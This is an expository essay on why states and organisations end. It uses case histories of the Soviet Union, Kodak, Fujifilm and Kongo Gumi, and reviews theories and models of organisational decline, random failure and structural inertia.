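- Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic reforms in 1992, stressed money in *Collapse of an Empire*. The state used oil revenue to import grain, and when the oil price fell in the mid-1980s it borrowed until lenders stopped.
- Vladislav Zubok, in *Collapse* (2021), put much more weight on Gorbachev's economic reforms and leadership, and argued that the outcome was not inevitable.
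- Mark Beissinger, in *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002), studied thousands of protests and found that success in one republic encouraged nationalists in the next.
- Serhii Plokhy, in *The Last Empire* (2014), concentrated on the final months, when Ukraine would not stay and Russia's leaders did not want a union without it.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different things. Gaidar explains why the state was short of money, Beissinger how demands for independence spread, and Plokhy why the last attempts to save the union failed. The main disagreement is over whether the Soviet Union would have survived without Gorbachev's reforms. A weak economy was probably not enough to end it, since poorer communist states such as North Korea outlasted it. The reforms better explain why it ended when it did. But nobody can test what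 would have happened under another leader, and without the reforms the Soviet Union might still have collapsed later.

The Soviet Union broke up along lines its founders had drawn. The borders between republics became international borders, and the republics' ministries became national governments. In Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan the Communist leaders stayed on as presidents. Russia took over the Soviet seat at the United Nations and the embassies, and later took on the foreign debt and all the nuclear weapons.

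### Kodak and Fujifilm

Worldwide demand for photographic film peaked around 2000 and fell by roughly nine-tenths over the next decade as people switched to digital cameras and then phones. The two largest producers, Kodak in the United States and Fujifilm in Japan, had depended on film for much of their profit. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, while Fujifilm remained large and profitable.

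The usual explanation is that Kodak refused to change. According to an opinion article from London Business School, Kodak invented digital photography and set up a separate division for it, but decided that the technology could not make money and hoped it would go away. Kodak engineer Steven Sasson built a digital camera in 1975, and an internal study in 1981 warned that digital technology could replace film, but estimated that the company had about ten years to prepare.

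Kodak spent billions of dollars on digital photography and by 2005 sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company. Willy Shih, who had run Kodak's consumer digital business, argued in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016) that the problem was the new industry. Making colour film meant coating many thin layers of chemicals with extreme precision, which very few companies could do, so those few earned high profits. But any electronics firm could buy the parts for a digital camera, so Kodak could win customers in the new market without earning anything like its old profits. Phones soon took most of that market too. Shih had reason to prefer an explanation that didn't blame Kodak's managers, but Kodak's leading position in 2005 is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply stuck with film.

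Fujifilm's history also supports Shih, because digital cameras did not save it. Under Shigetaka Komori, who became president in 2000, it closed film plants, cut thousands of jobs and looked for other uses for its chemists' knowledge. It expanded production of the thin plastic films used in liquid-crystal screens. In 2007 it launched a skincare line based on its knowledge of collagen and of the chemicals that stop photographs fading, and in 2008 it bought a drug company. It also took majority control of Fuji Xerox, a large copier business, in 2001.

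Kodak once had similar options. It owned a large chemical company and in 1988 paid $5.1 billion for a drug maker, but in 1994 it gave up both to reduce its debts and concentrate on photography. It sold its medical imaging business in 2007. If its managers made a fatal mistake, it was probably narrowing the company just before its main market disappeared. Such a mistake would have been hard to see in 1994, when film was still very profitable and the new businesses had left Kodak with heavy debts.

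Kodak also had large pension obligations, and Fujifilm had more cash to pay for the change. With only two companies to compare, we cannot tell how much of the difference in outcome came from strategy and how much from money.

Kodak's bankruptcy wiped out its shareholders, but the company survived as a legal entity. It sold a large collection of digital imaging patents for about $525 million and handed its consumer film and document-scanning businesses to its British pension fund to settle what it owed the fund. In September 2013 it came out of bankruptcy as a much smaller company that mainly served commercial printers, and it still makes film.

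### Kongo Gumi

Kongo Gumi, a builder of Buddhist temples in Osaka, was widely known as the oldest company in the world. By tradition it began in 578, when Prince Shōtoku brought carpenters from the Korean kingdom of Baekje to build the temple of Shitennō-ji. That date is doubtful, because Herrera's *Building on Tradition* gives the prince's birth year as 572, which would make him about six. A Korean study of the firm's origins, *세계 최장수 기업 곤고구미(金剛組)의 성립 배경에 관한 연구* (2016), notes that the official histories do not record the founder's arrival in 578. An early Japanese chronicle does mention a temple builder sent in 577, and the study concludes that he was probably the founder. The scroll that lists the family's 40 generations dates from the seventeenth century, about a thousand years after the supposed founding. The firm was certainly very old, but nobody can confirm that it was 1,400 years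 old.

Shitennō-ji gave Kongō Gumi steady work. Wars and disasters wholly or partly destroyed the temple at least seven times, and the Kongō family's carpenters rebuilt it. When choosing leaders, the family passed over eldest sons who were not up to the job and, according to Open Culture's *How the Oldest Company in the World, Japan’s Temple-Builder Kongō Gumi* (2024), sought out capable sons-in-law. According to Herrera, the 37th head killed himself during the interwar depression because he could not provide for his family and craftsmen. His widow, Yoshie, took over, kept the firm in business by making wooden coffins, and separated the management from the carpentry.

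The company failed because of property speculation. *The End of a 1,400-Year-Old Business* (2007) describes how it borrowed heavily in the 1980s to invest in real estate, which lost much of its value when Japan's property bubble burst. From 1998 people gave less to temples, and temples ordered less building. By 2004 revenue had fallen by 35 per cent, to $67.6 million.

The same article puts the company's debts at $343 million, about five times its annual revenue. Other accounts say it owed about ¥4 billion, or some $34 million at the exchange rate of the time, when the old company went bankrupt. The figures may be from different dates, but a misplaced decimal point seems more likely.

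Takamatsu Construction Group, a larger builder, separated Kongo Gumi's temple business from its debts. According to the group's *有価証券報告書* (2026), its annual report to Japan's financial regulator, it set up a new company in November 2005, which took over the whole temple-building business in January 2006 under the name Kongo Gumi. The old company changed its name, kept the real estate and went bankrupt that July. INSEAD's *Kongō Gumi* (2023), a business-school case study, therefore dates the end of the family business to 2006. In a 2025 announcement, Takamatsu Construction Group said the present firm was founded in 578 and established in January 2006.

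Most of the employees moved to the new company. The carpenters still work in eight independent groups. Herrera found that more than 120 carpenters and other staff gathered twice a month to thank Prince Shōtoku. Open Culture quotes a Nikkei Asia report that by 2020 only one member of the Kongo family still worked there. She was a daughter of the 40th head and held the title of 41st.

Toshitaka Kongō, the firm's 39th head, blamed its loss of independence largely on weak demand for temples. The evidence points more towards the property debts, since Takamatsu still runs the temple business two decades later. Nakamura Shaji, a temple builder that traces its origins to 970, had a similar history. According to Shinkin Central Bank's *環境激変に挑む中小企業の「危機対応」②（建設業編）* (2021), a study of how small Japanese builders handle crises, it had grown into a general contractor with sales of more than ¥10 billion,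 only about a fifth of them from temples. When cuts in public works and fierce competition pushed it into crisis, its managers moved about 20 temple staff into a separate company, which Kongo Gumi bought in 2007. Both firms had expanded beyond temples into markets that then shrank sharply, as total construction spending in Japan fell from ¥83 trillion in 1992 to ¥41 trillion in 2010.

### What six endings can establish

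| Organisation | Trigger | Underlying weakness | What survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aztec Empire, 1428–1521 | Siege by Spaniards and local allies | Subjects and neighbours ready to change sides | City-states, local nobles, tribute |
| Eastern Roman state, to 1453 | Ottoman siege | Lost tax base, civil wars | Church hierarchy, language, texts |
| East India Company, 1600–1874 | Rebellion of 1857 | Powers that Parliament could withdraw | Officials, armies, administration |
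| Soviet Union, 1922–1991 | Failed coup, Ukraine's vote | Weak economy; republics held together by one party | Republics' governments and borders |
| Kodak, bankrupt in 2012 | Collapse of film sales | Dependence on one very profitable product | Legal company, patents, some film-making |
| Kongo Gumi, by tradition 578–2006 | Debts it could not repay | Property borrowing, falling demand | Carpenters, methods, name |

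In most of these cases, the parts that survived could already work without the centre. Aztec city-states had their own rulers, Soviet republics had their own ministries, and Kongo Gumi's carpenters had their own workgroups. This may be a general pattern, but it needs testing on cases that were not chosen for having interesting endings.

One well-documented case is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. The eastern Roman state lasted another eight centuries after losing most of its revenue, and Fujifilm remained profitable after losing its main market. Large, old organisations can therefore renew themselves, although we cannot infer from two examples how often they succeed. Case histories also record the order of events, which a list of start and end dates leaves out. For example, Parliament had taken most of the East India Company's independence before the Indian rebellion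 of 1857, so the rebellion can't have caused that loss.

Cases like these cannot show how common each kind of ending is, because people remember sieges, revolutions and famous bankruptcies, while most organisations disappear with less drama. A reader who judged by famous cases would badly overestimate the risk of bankruptcy. Among listed North American companies, mergers and acquisitions accounted for ten times as many exits as bankruptcy, yet the table includes no ordinary mergers.

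Researchers also cannot identify the causes of failure by studying only organisations that failed. Suppose that 90 of 100 builders that went bankrupt had borrowed heavily to buy property, but so had 900 of the 1,000 that survived. Heavy borrowing was equally common in both groups, so these figures are not evidence that it caused the bankruptcies. To find the causes, researchers have to compare organisations that ended with similar ones that did not. Comparing Kodak with Fujifilm is a start, but with only two companies, too many other differences could explain the outcome.

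Hindsight makes the problem worse, because the same trait can explain success or failure. Writers praise Kongo Gumi's flexibility in building offices and houses when the government turned against Buddhism in the nineteenth century, but criticise it for abandoning what it knew when it moved into property in the 1980s. In 2003 the Los Angeles Times' *14-Century-Old Japanese Firm’s Longevity Secret* presented the firm as proof that a focused business can survive almost anything, including the collapse of Japan's bubble economy. The firm already had the property debts that ended its independence less than three years later.

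## Theories of why organisations and states decline

Most theories of why states and organisations end combine a slow loss of strength with a sudden shock. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist and co-author of *The vulnerability of aging states*, said in Washington State University's press release that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, whose effect depends on what is already happening inside a society. If serious shocks arrive at a rate of s a year, and a state of age a has a chance p(a) of falling to each one, its hazard rate is

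λ(a) = s × p(a).

Suppose a serious shock comes once every 25 years on average, so s is 0.04. If a shock has a 5 per cent chance of ending a young state and a 15 per cent chance of ending an old one, the hazard rises from 0.002 to 0.006 a year, even though wars and droughts are no more frequent. Theories of decline try to explain why p, the chance that a shock ends the state, would rise with age. *The vulnerability of aging states* lists environmental degradation, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions (those that let a few people take wealth from the rest) as possible reasons.

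### Why states might weaken with age

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter attributed collapse to growing complexity. Societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists, soldiers and rules, all of which require money and energy. They tend to use the cheapest and most effective solutions first, so each later addition costs more and achieves less. Eventually a state spends nearly everything it collects on maintaining what it already has, and it collapses after a shock it could once have survived. In Tainter's main example, Rome's early conquests paid for themselves with plunder, but defending the conquered land was a permanent cost. Emperors covered it partly by reducing the silver in their coins, which were almost pure under Augustus and less than 5 per cent silver by about 270.

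On this theory, the hazard should keep rising for as long as a state adds complexity. The measured hazard for states stops rising after about 200 years, which fits the theory only if the oldest states found a way to simplify, as some did. Tim Lenton, another co-author of the survival study, told Washington State University that the societies that survived crises had to reinvent themselves. The eastern Roman state, for example, adopted cheaper, locally supplied armies.

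The eastern Roman state is also a problem for Tainter's theory. In the fifth century it had much the same laws, taxes and bureaucracy as the western empire, yet only the western one fell. If the East survived because it was richer and less exposed to invasion, then wealth and geography explain the difference rather than complexity. Nobody has measured the returns to complexity over the whole life of a state, so it is too easy to assume they were low in any state that collapsed.

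The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that interest groups cause nations to decline. Suppose a tariff would bring ten sugar producers £1 million each. Each producer has a good reason to pay for lobbying, but the millions of consumers who would lose a few pounds each do not. If the producers earn 1 per cent of national income and the tariff reduces national income by £100 million, they bear only about £1 million of the loss and gain about £9 million overall. They would gain from any such policy that cost the country less than 100 times what it brought them. These groups take a long time to organise but rarely disband, so a stable country accumulates them. They block new technology and reforms that threaten their share of income, which slows the economy.

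Olson counts the years from a society's last great upheaval, because war, occupation or revolution can sweep away the old interest groups. He used this to explain why West Germany and Japan grew so much faster than Britain after 1945. He also compared the American states and found that growth tended to be slower in those that had gone longer without a major disruption. If slow growth makes a state fragile, its risk of ending should rise with the years since the last upheaval, and perhaps level off once every interest group that can form has formed.

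But a country can grow slowly for a long time without collapsing. Britain, Olson's leading example of a country held back by interest groups, has had no revolution or foreign conquest since 1688, which makes it one of the most durable states in the world. West Germany and Japan also grew quickly for another reason. They had lost factories but kept skilled workers, and countries in that position usually grow fast while they rebuild. The evidence therefore supports Olson's theory better as an explanation of why rich, stable countries find reform difficult than of why states end.

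In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp attributes collapse to elites. Kemp's "Goliaths" are societies in which a few people dominate the rest and control their labour and resources. Elites who compete for status take a growing share of the wealth and capture the institutions that might restrain them. The resulting inequality leads to corruption, conflict within the elite and a population with little reason to defend the state, and a shock then causes the state to collapse. Kemp adds that more democratic societies tend to last longer, and that ordinary people were often healthier before large states existed.

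Kemp's theory accounts for the plateau better than Tainter's, because extraction has a natural limit. If a farming society produces 1.25 times what its people need to survive, the elite can take at most a fifth of the output without starving the workforce. Once it takes that much, inequality cannot rise further, so the hazard should level off. The Aztec Empire also fits the theory, because its tributaries changed sides when they saw the chance.

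It is hard to tell whether inequality helps to end states or merely coincides with their ending. The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that inequality usually grows during long periods of stability and has been sharply reduced mainly by mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague. If so, old states would be very unequal shortly before they ended whether or not inequality helped to end them. Many very unequal states also lasted for centuries. The rising hazard curve cannot settle the question, because Kemp helped to produce it and his book draws on the same databases. A better test would compare states of the same age and region to see whether the more unequal ones ended sooner.

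All three theories also assume that the hazard rises with age. If Arbesman and Ciliberti are right that it is constant, these mechanisms explain at most individual collapses.

### Four liabilities of organisations

Sociologists who study organisations have better data and have broken the problem into smaller parts. They use "liability" to mean anything that raises an organisation's risk of failure at a particular stage of its life.

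| Liability | Proposed cause | Predicted hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newness | Unfamiliar roles, colleagues who are strangers, few loyal customers | Highest at founding, then falls |
| Adolescence | The founders' money and goodwill run out | Low at first, soon reaches a peak, then falls |
| Senescence | Rules, habits and vested interests pile up inside | Rises with age in any environment |
| Obsolescence | Tastes or technology change faster than the organisation | Rises with age where the environment is changing |

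Arthur Stinchcombe proposed the liability of newness in 1965, and it fits American start-ups well, since their risk of failure falls steeply early on. Most later studies began too late in an organisation's life to test it properly, because they used registers of established firms. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, used an American survey that screened 31,845 people to find those just starting a business, then followed the ventures month by month. The early risk of failure was much higher than earlier research had found. Few conditions at founding made much difference to survival. The founders' later actions, such as raising more money, establishing routines and getting outsiders to recognise the business, mattered more.

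Founders presumably put more money and effort into ventures that are already going well, which could also explain the last finding. Yang and Aldrich partly addressed this objection by showing that their results held after they controlled for financial performance, but founders may know things about their prospects that the accounts do not yet show.

Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler proposed the liability of adolescence in 1990. A new firm usually has some savings, and its founders and backers are reluctant to give up at once, so it tends to carry on even after a terrible first month. The risk of failure peaks when these initial resources run out. Mahmood, in *Survival of Newly Founded Businesses*, found that a log-logistic curve of this shape described new establishments fairly well in every industry examined. A log-logistic curve can either fall from the start or rise to a single peak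 and then fall, so it can distinguish adolescence from newness but cannot detect a second rise in old age.

Whether a study finds a liability of newness or of adolescence depends partly on the point from which it measures a firm's age. Ventures that fail before registering never appear in a business register, and those that do register have already gathered some resources. This may also explain why newly listed companies have a low risk of failure at first. Both liabilities may be real. Many ventures may fail before the firm properly exists, and those that survive may then be safe for a short time.

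Fackler, Schnabel and Wagner (2016) studied West German workplaces between 1975 and 2006. They found that the risk of closure was much higher in a workplace's first five years, was lowest at ages 15 to 18, and then rose again. Unlike the FTSE 100 sample, their data include workplaces that stayed open. But the data cover individual workplaces, not whole companies, so some of the closures may be branches or factories that a surviving company shut.

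Senescence is harder to demonstrate because old organisations also tend to be large, and large ones fail less often. James Ranger-Moore's 1997 study of life insurance companies held size constant and estimated that age alone made a ten-year-old company four times as likely to fail as a one-year-old, and a 100-year-old company 15 times as likely. The table uses an invented population of firms to show how risk can rise with age among firms of the same size even when survival records show young firms failing most often. It gives the annual risk of failure and the number of firms in each group.

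| Age | Small firms | Large firms | All firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young | 10% (90 firms) | 2% (10 firms) | 9.2% |
| Old | 12% (30 firms) | 4% (70 firms) | 6.4% |

Old firms are more likely to fail than young firms of the same size, but old firms as a whole are less likely to fail because more of them are large. The right comparison depends on why they are large. If firms grow as they age, growth is one of the benefits of age, and holding size constant removes that benefit while leaving all the drawbacks. If firms stay the same size and the small ones die early, holding size constant corrects for the fact that the surviving firms were larger all along.

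In *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances*, Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos lean towards the second reading and point out that sorting can make the average survivor richer even while every firm is getting poorer. Both probably happen in most industries, and researchers can separate them only by following each firm's size from year to year.

An organisation can become obsolete even when it works as well as ever. Jesper Sørensen and Toby Stuart tested this idea in 2000 using patents from semiconductor and biotechnology companies. Experience helped older companies produce more patents, but their inventions kept up less well with the latest developments in the field.

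Patents are only indirect evidence of survival, though. A company can be slow to innovate and still survive, and an old one with enough money can sometimes buy what it failed to invent. Stuart described one such case in *How Organizational Aging Affects Innovation*, published in strategy+business. The start-up Webvan spent $1.2 billion on home grocery delivery in the United States and went out of business. Royal Ahold, an old Dutch supermarket group, waited until 2000 and then bought a rival service, Peapod, for less than a tenth of what Webvan had lost.

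Le Mens and colleagues turned obsolescence into a mathematical model. An organisation's share of its market is

share = A / (A + C),

where A is the appeal of what it offers and C is the total appeal of its rivals. Its appeal depends on how well its product fits current tastes and how well it serves its customers. Experience improves the service, but as the organisation ages it adapts more slowly, and at some point tastes begin to move faster than it can follow. Take a pub with an appeal of 2 whose rivals have a total appeal of 18. It gets 10 per cent of the trade. If its appeal halves, its share falls to about 5 per cent, and if it needs 7 per cent to cover its costs, it starts to use up its savings. The rivals need not have improved at all. New pubs that suit current tastes only have to replace the old ones that no longer do.

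In the model, the shape of an organisation's hazard curve depends on whether it covers its costs from the start. If it does, its hazard falls and later rises. If it loses money at first but becomes profitable, its hazard rises, falls and then rises again. Where tastes hardly change, as with churches or neighbourhood bakeries, the late rise should be weak or absent.

Le Mens and colleagues fitted the model to 929 American brewpubs and 553 microbreweries. They estimated that a typical brewpub began to accumulate resources after 3.9 years and to lose them after 12.6. For microbreweries, the estimate of obsolescence was close to zero and too imprecise to show whether obsolescence affected them. The brewpub result is also weaker than it looks, because the brewpubs operated mostly between 1980 and 1997. A brewpub would have had to open by about 1984 to reach the second turning point in that period,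 and very few can have done so. The estimated decline in later life therefore depends heavily on the shape of curve the model assumes.

### Overheads in large companies

In *Scale* (2017), the physicist Geoffrey West argued that as a company grows, administration takes up more of its effort, research gets a smaller share of its spending, and sales per employee fall. If sales rose with the 0.9 power of the number of employees, for example, a company with ten times the staff would have only 7.9 times the sales, or about a fifth less per person. In West's account, growth then slows, and costs come so close to income that a bad year can put the company out of business.

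The evidence mostly contradicts this account's prediction that large companies should be more fragile than small ones. Fackler and colleagues found that the risk of closure fell as workplaces got larger, and Daepp's own data showed that companies that were larger when they listed tended to last longer. The risk also did not rise with time on the stock market, although it should if companies become more fragile as they grow. West may still be right that overheads slow growth and crowd out research. But large companies also have more savings, better credit and more than one product, and these advantages seem to outweigh the overheads.

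### Failure by chance

Organisations can also fail without decaying. Daniel Levinthal showed this in 1991 with a model in which a firm has a stock of capital, including its money, reputation and goodwill. Each year the stock rises or falls by a random amount, and the firm fails when the stock reaches zero (a random walk with an absorbing barrier). The firm's methods never get worse, and its age does not affect the yearly changes.

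Let c be the starting capital, μ the average gain per year and σ² the variance of the yearly changes. If μ is zero or negative, the firm is certain to fail in the end, because sooner or later a run of bad luck will exceed any reserve. If μ is positive, the chance that it ever fails is

P = exp(−2μc/σ²).

The formula follows from two facts about the chance of failure. To lose all its capital, a firm must first lose half of it and then lose the other half, and each loss is equally likely because the odds depend only on the distance to fall. The chance of losing everything is therefore the square of the chance of losing half. The same reasoning holds however the capital is divided, so the chance of failure with capital c must have the form exp(−kc), where k is a constant. The chance of eventual failure must also equal the average of what it could be a moment later, which requires −kμ + k²σ²/2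 = 0. Since k can't be zero when the trend is upward, it must be 2μ/σ².

A firm with starting capital c = 10, average yearly gain μ = 0.1 and typical yearly fluctuation σ = 1 has an exp(−2), or about 13.5 per cent, chance of ever failing. The other 86.5 per cent of such firms last for ever, even though their average gain is only a tenth the size of a typical fluctuation. Organisations therefore do not logically have to fail, and in the model a modest upward trend is enough for most firms to survive. Early luck matters a great deal, because a firm that reaches a capital of 30 has only a 0.25 per cent chance of ever failing.

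By the same formula, a firm can easily have both heavy overheads and a low risk of failure, which matters for West's argument. If a firm doubles its capital while its overheads halve its average gain, μc stays the same, and so does the chance of failure, as long as the fluctuations are no larger.

Real companies fall short of this kind of immortality for at least two reasons. First, the model leaves out disasters and takeovers that no reserve could prevent. Even a constant 0.1 per cent annual risk of one of these would end half of all firms within 700 years. Second, owners want profits paid out to them rather than kept in reserve. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti pointed out in 1957 that an insurance company that pays out everything above a fixed reserve is certain to fail eventually, however profitable it is, because its reserve never grows beyond that level. Many shareholders would accept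 this, since they value dividends now more than a company that survives for ever.

### Why survival curves cannot separate ageing from chance

Levinthal's model produces patterns that look like stages of life. The table gives the annual hazard among survivors in two versions of the model, both with capital starting at 10. In the first, capital has no trend and typically fluctuates by 1 a year. In the second, it falls by 0.04 a year on average and typically fluctuates by 0.5.

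| Age in years | No trend | Steady decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.38% | under 0.01% |
| 40 | 0.51% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.35% | 0.47% |
| 200 | 0.21% | 0.57% |
| 400 | 0.11% | 0.52% |

With no trend, the hazard is low at first because it takes time to use up the starting capital. It peaks at around 40 years and then falls, since most of the surviving organisations have had good luck and built up reserves. This matches the liability of adolescence, although nothing about the organisations has changed except their luck. With a starting capital of 2 instead of 10, the peak would come in the second year, and annual records would show something close to a liability of newness.

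The version with steady decline is close to the curve that Scheffer and colleagues measured for states. The hazard climbs for almost two centuries and then stays nearly flat, and half of the states are gone after about 190 years. Every state in this version loses strength at the same average rate at age 400 as at age 20, so sorting alone produces the plateau, and a theory of decline such as Tainter's doesn't need a special reason for it. Luck alone would not give this curve. The version without a trend has a similar half-life, about 220 years, but its hazard peaks far too early. Other models could fit the measured curve equally well, including one in which states do stop weakening at age 200.

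Chance is a serious rival to the theories of decline. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* argues that random variation accounts for several regularities that researchers had attributed to systematic causes. Chance can also hide real decay. According to Le Mens and colleagues, when Levinthal fitted a standard hazard curve to one set of organisations, the results suggested a liability of newness (a higher risk of failure among young organisations), but fitting a random walk to the same organisations suggested that they were becoming weaker with age.

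To separate decay from luck, researchers would need yearly records of capital, debts and income for every organisation in a population, including those that later failed. They could then check whether the average yearly gain falls with age, and compare how often old and young organisations with equal reserves failed in the same recession or drought. If the old ones failed more often, age itself would be doing some harm. To find out which theory explains the harm, researchers would have to measure each theory's proposed cause well before the end: administrative costs for Tainter, organised lobbies for Olson, and the elite's share of income for Kemp.

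Modern companies publish much of this information in their accounts. Ancient states left far less, although the silver content of their coins sometimes roughly shows how short of money they were. A state's most important reserve may be the soldiers who would stay loyal in a crisis, and their number can't be estimated from coins.

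## Whether organisations can remake themselves

An organisation weakened by falling behind its surroundings can try to change, and the eastern Roman state and Fujifilm both succeeded. But in the 1980s two American sociologists argued that the attempt is usually dangerous, and that competition favours organisations that rarely make it.

### Why selection favours organisations that resist change

Michael Hannan and John Freeman set out this argument in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). They began with the idea that customers, investors and staff want an organisation to be reliable and accountable. A reliable organisation delivers what it promised on time, and an accountable one can show afterwards how it used its resources and which rules led to each decision. People will often put up with some waste to get these qualities. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and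 Amburgey, 1991) gives the example of Eastern Air Lines, which guaranteed a seat to everyone who turned up for its shuttle. On 12 June 1961 it provided an extra aircraft for a single passenger, and the publicity more than made up for the loss on the flight.

To be reliable, an organisation has to do tomorrow what it did today, whoever is on duty. It therefore needs standard routines, formal goals and fixed roles. But these make it hard to change, because staff have learned the existing routines and many owe their positions to them.

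A reorganisation disrupts an organisation's routines, so for a while it becomes less reliable, and its customers and backers may leave. Organisations that reorganise often should therefore fail sooner, and most of the survivors will be ones that change slowly, a trait Hannan and Freeman called structural inertia. They treated rigidity as a by-product of the qualities that keep organisations alive, which nearly reverses the popular view that rigid companies fail.

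An organisation is inert if it changes more slowly than its surroundings. A university that takes five years to redesign a degree is inert if the subject changes every two years, but not if the subject changes every thirty. Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to grow with age and size, as routines become fixed and controls multiply.

They also limited the argument to an organisation's core, meaning its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and broad marketing strategy. Changes at the periphery, such as joint ventures or shared directors, should do little harm and may even protect the core. For a newspaper, moving from party politics to business news would change the core, while sharing a printing press with a rival would be a peripheral change.

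The sorting that lowers a population's average hazard can also make the population more rigid, even if no member changes. If half the organisations are flexible, with a hazard of 0.05 a year, and half are rigid, with a hazard of 0.03, about 73 per cent of those left after 50 years will be rigid. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, proved a general version of this result for a closed population, one that no new organisations enter. Real industries are open to start-ups, which bring in new methods. If the theory is right, an industry can therefore adapt by replacing its members, but this does not help existing members survive.

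Hannan, Pólos and Carroll later wrote in *Cascading Organizational Change* that restricting the theory to these four core features "now seems unfounded", and that researchers had counted a very wide variety of features as core. If researchers can decide which features are core after seeing which changes were dangerous, the theory can hardly fail a test.

They proposed to judge a change by how many other changes it forces. When one unit changes its rules, the units under it may find that their usual practice now breaks them. Each has to adjust, and its adjustment can put other units in breach. While units reorganise they miss opportunities, which leaves the organisation with fewer resources and a higher hazard. A simplified version shows how quickly this can grow. If each change forces R further changes on average, and R is below 1, the expected total is

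1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R).

A single decision leads to two changes in total when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If each change takes one unit three months, the changes take up six months of the units' time in the first case and two and a half years in the second. Change should therefore be much more dangerous for tightly connected organisations than for loosely connected ones, even when the initial decision is the same.

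General Motors went through such a cascade after it adopted a decentralised structure in 1920. Its later head, Alfred Sloan, recalled that nobody could deduce from the plan what each division would decide for itself. The company had to work out new product, financial and coordination policies to fit the structure. It still overtook Ford within the decade, so an organisation can survive a long cascade.

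### What happened to organisations that changed

Testing the theory requires long-term records of many organisations and the date of each major change. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett used such records for 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years in *Resetting The Clock* (1993). When a newspaper changed, its risk of failure rose at once, then the increase faded with time. The title refers to the idea that a major change again exposes an old organisation to the liability of newness.

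After a newspaper made one change, it was also more likely to make another of the same type, and this effect faded too. It was therefore especially likely to change again while it was still weak from the last change.

A change can be harmful at first and worthwhile later because the extra risk fades. Suppose a change initially adds J to the annual hazard, and this addition decays exponentially with a time constant of τ years. The total extra hazard is J × τ. If J is 0.06 and τ is two years (both invented figures), the total is 0.12, enough to end about 11 per cent of the organisations that make the change. If the change also permanently lowers the hazard from 0.05 to 0.04, the benefit takes about 12 years to make up for the extra risk. An organisation that replaces each reform with another after five years bears the extra risk every time and never keeps a reform long enough for the benefit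 to make up for it.

The newspaper result may also be explained by organisations in trouble being more likely to attempt change. The table shows 1,000 invented firms, of which 200 are in trouble and have a 20 per cent chance of failing within the year. The other 800 are healthy and have a 2 per cent chance. Half of the troubled firms and a tenth of the healthy ones make a major change, which does not alter any firm's chance of failing.

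| | Firms that change | Firms that do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In trouble | 100 | 100 |
| Healthy | 80 | 720 |
| Expected failures in a year | 21.6 | 34.4 |
| Failure rate | 12% | 4.2% |

The firms that changed would fail almost three times as often as those that did not, even though changing did them no harm. Their failure rate would also fall over time, because the troubled firms drop out first. After ten years it would be below 5 per cent, although none of the survivors had recovered. The bias can also make change look safer than it is, because a major change costs money and rich organisations can best afford one.

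Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing organisations whose finances were similar before the change. It would be even better to study a change that a new law forced on healthy and failing organisations alike. Until somebody rules out the effect of prior trouble, the Finnish data are good evidence that change and danger occur together, but weaker evidence that change causes the danger.

Kelly and Amburgey found a different result among American airlines. They followed 136 airlines from 1962 to 1985 and recorded four kinds of strategic change: broadening what the airline carried, for example by adding freight to passengers; narrowing it to one product; buying other businesses; and selling off whole groups of subsidiaries. None of the four had a statistically significant effect on the risk of failure.

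This is only weak evidence that the changes were safe. The analysis covered 62 failures, and airlines sold off subsidiaries in this way only ten times. The point estimate is that each sale doubled the hazard of failure, but the 95 per cent range runs from a cut of about a third to a sixfold increase. Airlines that live longer have more time to change, so a plain count of changes would make change look protective. Kelly and Amburgey avoided this mistake by updating each airline's count over time and comparing airlines on the changes made up to each date.

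They also studied airlines after October 1978, when the American government stopped controlling fares and entry to the market. Before accounting for each airline's history of changes, they found that three of the four kinds of strategic change became less common. They treated this as evidence against inertia theory, which they took to predict more change when conditions change. The finding could just as well support the theory, because Hannan and Freeman defined inertia as changing more slowly than the surroundings. An airline that changes its strategy less often just after its market has been transformed fits that definition well.

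Airlines that made one kind of change became more likely to make the same kind again and, in general, less likely to make other kinds. An organisation can therefore reorganise for years and still be unable to do anything new.

Kelly and Amburgey also reviewed two earlier tests. Among voluntary organisations in Toronto, a change of sponsor or service area went with a higher risk of failure, but a change of goals or structure did not. Replacing the chief executive, which they classed as a peripheral change, went with a lower risk. Among savings and loan associations in California, three core changes went with a higher risk and five did not. Including the airlines, five of the 16 core changes tested went with a significantly higher risk. This count is a crude measure, because small samples miss real effects. Still, these results do not support a general rule that core change is dangerous, and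 Hannan and Freeman's list gave no way to predict which core changes would be. In 2003, though, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll drew on a further decade of research and judged that the evidence generally supported the theory's basic insights.

The prediction that older organisations change less was less well supported. In Toronto, voluntary organisations and day-care centres became more likely to make core changes as they aged. Older airlines were less likely to make some strategic changes but not others.

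In *A Time to Grow and a Time to Die*, Barron, West and Hannan (1994) studied credit unions in New York City between 1914 and 1990. A credit union is a savings and lending cooperative whose members share something, such as an employer or a parish. Old and small credit unions were the most likely to fail, while young and small ones grew fastest. Differences in size had obscured the effect of age on failure, a common problem in studies of senescence. In a summary for the industry, Hannan, West and Barron attributed the link between age and failure to some credit unions becoming inflexible and failing to adapt.

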